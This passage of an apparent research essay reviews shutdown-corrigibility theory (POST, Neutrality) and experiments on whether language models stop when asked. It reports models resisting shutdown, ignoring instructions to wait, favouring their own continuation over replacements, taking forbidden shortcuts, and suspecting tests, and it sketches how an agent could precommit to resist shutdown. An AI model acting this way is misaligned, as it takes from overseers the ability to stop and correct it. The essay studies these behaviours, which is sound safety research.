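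Language models trained with DReST, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also scored high on neutrality and close to the maximum on usefulness. The researchers then tested the models in a new setting, where they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DReST reduced the share of answers that chose this option by 5 to 20 percentage points in all four models. When influencing shutdown brought only a small benefit, the reduction was 17 to 27 points.

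The payment test is more informative for safety because Neutrality is a claim about payments. The models had learned something that carried over to a new kind of question, but a reduction of 5 to 20 points doesn't show that they satisfied Neutrality, since an agent that did would never pay. An even split between short and long runs is even weaker evidence, unless it persists as the long run offers increasingly more coins.

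### Acting on a plan

John Wentworth objects that an agent with gaps in its preferences will act as if they were complete once it has chosen a plan. Suppose a fact-finding agent turns down a short run with five facts for a long run with three. Under the rule that protects it from money pumps, it can't later accept a short run with four facts, because that is worse than the five-fact run it turned down. It now acts as if it preferred the long run, and might resist being shut down early with four facts. Petersen's rule for comparing plans has the same effect here.

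In this example, the agent must choose a length outright. In practice, every option leaves several shutdown times possible, and Thornley accepts that a POST agent's preferences among such options are complete, because Neutrality+ ranks those options. The gaps in the agent's preferences affect what it learns in training, and the resulting ranking ignores how likely each shutdown time is. Complete preferences in deployment aren't dangerous in themselves, but they would be if the agent had completed them in favour of longer runs.

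A tester who ran a sweetening test on such an agent's everyday choices would find no gaps, and might wrongly conclude that training had failed and that the Second and Third Theorems applied. To find the gaps, the tester has to offer the agent runs that end at known times and make sure it believes the offer. It would also help to test directly whether the agent will give something up to make early shutdown less likely.

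An independence test would also expose the agent. Suppose it can allow or resist shutdown tonight. If it allows shutdown, it earns $1 today and has an 80% chance of shutting down tonight. If it resists, it earns 50 cents and the chance falls to 20%. Either way, it earns $5 tomorrow if it is still running. Neutrality+ adds the agent's total earnings if it shuts down tonight to its total earnings if it keeps running. Allowing shutdown scores 1 + 6 = 7 and resisting scores 0.5 + 5.5 = 6, so the agent allows it.

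Now suppose the agent has to decide before a coin toss. On tails, it will face the choice above. On heads, it will earn $1 today and nothing tomorrow, and will certainly keep running until tomorrow. Its two-day runs earn $1.83 on average if it plans to allow shutdown on tails, and $3 if it plans to resist, because a larger share of them are then the profitable kind. The scores are now 1 + 1.83 = 2.83 for allowing shutdown and 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 for resisting. Mixing both options with the same third outcome has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

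The agent therefore has a reason to commit itself to resisting before the coin lands, even though it would allow shutdown afterwards. Thornley discusses a similar case in which the agent builds a robot to resist on its behalf. He replies that an agent can do this only if it can commit itself in advance, and that doing so will usually take resources. He adds that a neutral agent will use the method that takes the fewest resources, and that people will probably notice it.

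That reply is in tension with Thornley's answer to money pumps, that agents can make a plan and stick to it. An agent that sticks to any plan it makes can bind itself without giving anything up. To avoid this, developers would have to train agents to follow only the narrower rule about options already turned down. That rule never makes an agent with transitive preferences act against them, whereas resisting shutdown after the coin lands would mean doing so.

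### Requests and lost performance

Thorstad's first objection is that the First Theorem leaves out what happens when someone asks the agent to shut down. A dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked.

A request to stop can change the agent's preference in two ways. The request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about the results may come to prefer shutdown. All six of Thornley's conditions can still hold, but the agent no longer prefers the button to stay unpressed. Or the agent may care about respecting the request itself. Such an agent isn't indifferent to tampering after someone has asked it to stop, which violates one of the conditions.

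Thornley's worry about training applies to the second case, because the agent's respect for requests might be too weak or too narrow. Thorstad replies that an agent that doesn't always do what people want may still care enough about them to heed an urgent warning and avoid causing a catastrophe. This is a fair criticism of using the theorem to show that catastrophe is likely, but the theorem still holds for any agent that prefers to keep running after hearing the request. Testers should therefore measure the agent's preference after it has heard the request.

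*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also makes the preference depend on the instruction. It gives obeying the instruction absolute priority over the agent's other tasks, so no gain on a task can make up for any increase in the chance of disobedience. This requires giving up continuity. But such an agent would abandon any amount of useful work to reduce the chance of disobedience slightly.

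Thorstad also objects that POST reduces performance too much. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button to extend the run and collect two. An ordinary agent learns to press the button every time, but a neutral one presses it only half the time and averages 1.5 coins. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. Both agents could still get a perfect usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

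That loss comes from choosing lengths at random, which a POST agent would rarely do in deployment, where each option allows several lengths. But Neutrality can cause losses there too. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it isn't shut down early. Stealing raises the chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99%. The neutral agent steals because it gets $2 rather than $1 if it is shut down early, and $102 rather than $101 if it isn't. Its expected earnings fall from $100 to $3. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law, but that limits the damage only if people can recover from the first reckless act.

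### Correction beyond shutdown

Thornley's theorems cover only the pressing of a shutdown button. Corrigibility, which Nate Soares and colleagues introduced in 2015, is a broader idea. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes or creates new agents.

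POST also doesn't guarantee that an agent will accept changes to its goal. Suppose people want to change a paperclip maker's goal while it is running, and the change doesn't affect when it shuts down. The agent then compares two runs of the same length and prefers the one with more paperclips, so it may try to prevent the change. Thornley's plan avoids this by shutting the agent down before retraining it, but an agent that cares about what happens after its shutdown could still prefer that nobody retrain it.

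A neutral agent won't repair a broken shutdown button unless it has some other reason to, because the repair takes resources and changes only the probabilities of different shutdown times. Neutrality also doesn't rule out lying to people to get more paperclips in a run of a given length. As for new agents, Thornley expects exact copies of a neutral agent to be neutral too, and thinks that making a capable agent that isn't neutral would usually take a training process that people could watch for.

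## Experiments that could link coherence to shutdown behaviour

If one strict preference about shutdown is enough to make an agent resist it, the coherence of a model's other preferences may be of little use for predicting whether it will allow shutdown. Researchers have run many tests of whether language models allow shutdown, but mostly without measuring the same models' preferences.

### How often models fail to stop

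In the best-known test, a model works through a list of maths problems and learns partway through that asking for the next one will shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tried this on thirteen models and counted a model as resisting if it answered later questions. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to allow shutdown even if doing so interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown above every other instruction.

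In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) ran a similar test with a stricter measure that counted anything except immediately accepting shutdown as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs without an instruction to allow shutdown, and in 84% with one. It complied every time when the prompt gave shutdown priority and explained how to comply, even if the prompt also stated that a newer model would replace it. With the same prompts, o3 and o4-mini complied every time in 500 runs each. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown request came after they had finished the maths.

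A thousand runs without a failure make a true failure rate above 0.3% unlikely. But the clearer prompt changed two things at once. Some of Gemini's earlier failures were apparently attempts to accept shutdown by doing nothing.

The largest test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and asked seven models to respond. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (developers' real sessions with coding agents). The test used 50 tasks from each source, with six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials across the seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They refused, postponed or kept working in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6%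 on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

Those figures leave out replies that neither stopped nor continued the task, many of them empty or in the wrong format. Biyani and colleagues counted such replies as failures when they ran the requests without a signature check, so the table compares all failures to stop on Terminal-Bench, including these replies. The last column shows how many of 32 fake requests, hidden in files or data that the model read, made it stop when it could not check them.

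| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |

The signature check helped six models. DeepSeek did worse with it, mostly because some of its replies contained no decision, so it may have had trouble with the required format. Gemini almost always stopped for real requests, but it also stopped for most of the fake ones. A shutdown test therefore needs to include fake requests, because otherwise a model that stops for every request will get a perfect score.

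### Why these rates don't test the theory

None of these experiments measured the models' coherence, and a failure to stop can have many causes. In 39% of the non-compliant replies on Terminal-Bench, the model called the request suspicious. In 18% of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies with a usable label, the model accepted the request but used the command for postponing it. In other replies, the model put the task first, sometimes even though it had confirmed the signature. Qwen still failed to comply in 5.4% of the SWE-chat trials where it had confirmed the signature. These are the reasons the models stated, and they gave none in half of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench.

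Nobody appears to have published a study that measures both coherence and compliance with shutdown requests in the same models. The closest is *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), in which eight models played a game where they could choose 1, 2 or 3 points, but choosing 3 also brought a shutdown rated from 0 to 10 for severity. Other versions replaced shutdown with deletion, human oversight, less computing power or restricted abilities, or offered free time as a reward for choosing 2. The severity at which a model stops choosing 3 shows how bad a shutdown must be before avoiding it is worth one point to the model.

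Mikaelson and colleagues found coherent trade-offs in only five of the 48 combinations of model and outcome. This count is probably too low, because their top two categories required choice rates that never reversed direction across the eleven levels. With 50 trials per level, a model whose true rate fell steadily from 100% to 0% would show a reversal by chance more than half the time. Severity had a statistically significant effect on choices in 23 combinations.

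Two of their models also appear in the maths tests. GPT-5 usually took the extra point even with the most severe shutdown, yet it was one of the three models that resisted most in Schlatter and colleagues' test. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up the point to avoid all but the mildest shutdowns, yet it complied in every run once DeepMind's instructions were clear. This suggests that stated preferences about shutdown don't predict compliance, but the evidence is weak because the settings were so different. With reasoning, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was right in 98.2% of Ajayi and colleagues' direct comparisons between weaker and stronger versions of an outcome, so it was highly coherent by that measure. In *The Pushback Paradox* (Bühler, Exler and colleagues, 2026), it also ignored an instruction to wait in 19 of 20 trials. These two results fit the idea that coherence makes models harder to stop, but one model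 can't show this, and its successor, Opus 4.7, waited in all 20 trials.

A single score can also mix coherence with self-preservation. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered once as the current system and once as the replacement. The share of the 1,000 scenarios in which a model favoured whichever system it was playing ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Migliarini and colleagues treat this as a logical inconsistency, which it is if the outcomes are "the old system runs" and "the new system runs". But the same answers are consistent if the outcomes are "I run" and "I don't". The model may also just be playing the role it was given.

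### A joint experiment

A better experiment would measure a single model's coherence, its preference about stopping, and its compliance with instructions to stop, all with the same system prompt, temperature and amount of reasoning. For example, the model could answer customers' questions and earn credits for its user.

The tester could measure coherence over ordinary outcomes by having the model divide budgets among at least three goods and then computing the CCEI of its choices. Repeated triads would test transitivity, and pairs of gambles would test independence. None of these choices should mention shutdown.

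The tester would then offer the model a choice between ending its session now and continuing for another hour. Both options earn the user 100 credits, and another system will answer the remaining questions if the model stops. The tester raises the credits for stopping to 101, 102, 104, 108 and so on, then does the same for continuing. This sweetening test can distinguish indifference from a preferential gap and measure the strength of any preference. If the model continues when stopping earns 116 credits but stops for 132, the most it will give up to keep running is between 16 and 32 credits. The session should actually end when the model chooses to stop, because models' stated preferences have had little effect on the quality of their work.

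In half the trials, nobody would answer the remaining questions if the model stopped. A model that gives something up to continue only in those trials prefers to finish the job, and one that does so in both halves prefers to keep running. The theorem about tampering with a shutdown button applies to either preference.

For the compliance test, the tester would insert signed requests and some fake ones into other sessions. Some trials should replace the shutdown request with an instruction that is unrelated to stopping but requires the model to give up just as much. Bühler and colleagues ran a similar experiment that did not involve shutdown. They offered twelve models imaginary marshmallows and told them either to take a smaller reward now or to wait and give up a larger one. Seven models mostly followed both instructions. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 waited when told to but refused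 to take the smaller reward. A test with only the instruction to wait would not have distinguished those two from the obedient models.

The tester should also vary one condition at a time, as *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) did. The study gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an approved method and a shortcut, such as avoiding a shutdown or taking another team's resources. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials, or 5.1%. Blocking the approved method raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect. The rules forbade the shortcut just as clearly when the approved method was blocked, so unclear instructions can't easily explain the increase. This suggests that some models break a rule when nothing else will complete the task. However, two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds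 of the shortcut cases.

### What three explanations predict

A model might resist shutdown because it is coherent overall, because it has a strict preference for continuing to run, or because its instructions are unclear. The table shows what each explanation predicts, where "price" means what the model will give up to keep running.

| Comparison or change | Overall coherence | Strict preference for continuing | Unclear instructions |
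|---|---|---|---|
| Compare models with the same price and equally clear instructions | More coherent models resist more | No difference | No difference |
| Make the instructions clearer | Little change | Resistance falls only if the price falls | Resistance nearly disappears |
| Make choices between ordinary goods more coherent | Resistance rises | No change unless the price changes | No change |
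| Remove the preference about stopping | Little change | Resistance falls | No change while instructions stay unclear |

More than one explanation could be right, so the tester should estimate their effects together:

log(r / (1 − r)) = a + b·C + c·V + d·K + e·C·V,

where r is the probability that the model fails to stop, C is its coherence score, V is the price and K is the clarity of the instructions. The numbers b, c and d measure the separate effects. The last term allows coherence to matter only in combination with a preference for continuing. A model that wants to keep running but chooses inconsistently between gambles may not act on that preference, whereas a more coherent one would.

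The trials that measure how much a model will give up to stay on need to use the same instructions as the compliance test, because instructions can change preferences. This matters for interpreting DeepMind's result. One reader of the post argued that the models may well see that staying on helps with the task, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. A co-author replied that following instructions and wanting to finish the current task explain everything observed, without a general drive to survive. They agree about what happened in the runs, so compliance rates alone can't settle the matter. If the models would give something up to stay on under the vague prompt but nothing under the clear one, the clearer instructions worked by changing what the models preferred. If they would give up nothing under either prompt, they had probably just misunderstood the vague one.

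### Training a model to be more coherent

Models differ in many ways besides coherence, so a comparison between them can mislead. A stronger experiment would change one model's coherence and measure the effect. Andrews proposes a suitable training penalty. The trainer gives the model a role, has it divide budgets at varying prices, and minimises

ordinary training loss + λ(1 − CCEI),

where λ sets how much the penalty matters. Nobody has to decide which purchases are correct, because the penalty depends only on whether they fit together.

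Training a model to be more consistent could also make it resist shutdown more. Andrews warns that a model can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible goals. Suppose a model gives something up to keep running in 60% of situations and to stop in the other 40%. Training for consistency could lead it to give something up to keep running in all of them, which would improve its coherence score but increase its resistance to shutdown. The trainer should therefore start with a small, isolated model, measure throughout training how much it will give up to keep running, and stop training if that amount rises.

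The model might also raise its CCEI just by learning to split every budget equally. To check for a broader effect, the tester would look for better scores on triads and gambles that weren't in the training. A second copy of the model should get the same amount of training on budget questions without the penalty, since any extra training might affect how a model responds to shutdown requests.

Other methods directly target the preference about stopping. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) tests whether altering a small model's internal activity can shift its choices from "KEEP" to "STOP" without affecting its answers on other subjects. POST training aims to remove preferences between sessions of different lengths. If a strict preference for continuing causes shutdown resistance, either method should reduce that resistance while leaving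 the model's CCEI for ordinary goods about the same.

POST training could still look like a failure in *ShutdownMod*, where the model has to stop itself. A model with no preference between a short session and a long one may choose at random. It could then ignore half the requests without giving up anything to prevent a shutdown. Thornley, also one of the *ShutdownMod* researchers, designed POST to keep agents from resisting when someone else shuts them down. A fair test would therefore include sessions in which the tester shuts the model down unless it spends credits to delay the shutdown. This test would also show whether a model tries to prevent shutdown before anyone asks, which Biyani and colleagues say their method can't detect.

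### How many trials it takes

Failures to stop are rare in most of these tests, so small experiments reveal little. Bühler and colleagues ran 20 trials for each instruction, and a model that ignores 14% of requests has a 5% chance of obeying all 20.

Suppose training doubles the rate of non-compliance from 1.5% to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

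n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This gives 7.85 × 0.0439 / 0.000225, or about 1,530.

The formula assumes independent trials, but trials that share a task tend to have similar results. If each task supplies m trials and the correlation between them is ρ, the tester needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many trials as the formula gives. Biyani and colleagues ran 60 trials per task for each model. DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench was 3.6%, with a 95% interval from 1.5% to 6.2%. That interval is about three and a half times as wide as 3,000 independent trials would give, which implies a correlation of about 0.19. At that correlation, a tester running 60 trials per task would need about 19,000 trials per group, while one running six per task would need about 3,000, spread over 500 tasks. Kimi's results on Terminal-Bench varied only slightly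 more than independent trials would, so the problem isn't always this serious. Using the same tasks for both groups would also help.

Comparisons between models are limited by the number of models, which extra trials don't increase. With seven models, a correlation between coherence and resistance has to reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 29 models, and versions from the same developer may provide less information than independent ones. Training copies of a single model is therefore more practical, though the result might not apply to other models.

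### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it's in a test may be more likely to comply because it predicts that someone is watching, or less likely because it treats the shutdown as a puzzle to solve. In DeepMind's experiment, Gemini's output questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of non-compliant runs. When Gemini was instructed to allow shutdown, there were fewer non-compliant runs, but 89% of them included this suspicion. Without the corresponding figures for compliant runs, these percentages don't show that suspicion caused the non-compliance.

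Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The average was 95% for SWE-bench and 97% for Terminal-Bench, but 79% for SWE-chat. Genuine transcripts from deployed systems averaged 81% with the same judges, so the SWE-chat tests looked about as natural as real use. The shutdown request was still a strong clue that a transcript came from a test, because the SWE-chat recordings averaged only 43% without it. The judges' estimates don't measure what the tested models believed.

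In a joint experiment, models' ability to recognize tests could create a false link between coherence and compliance with shutdown. More capable models may choose more consistently and also be better at spotting tests. If they stop because they have spotted a test, coherence will appear to make models safer. The tester should therefore also put the budget questions and the offers to end a session inside recorded work, and have judges rate how closely all three parts of the experiment resemble real use. If the link weakens in the sessions that look most like real use, test recognition probably explains some of it.
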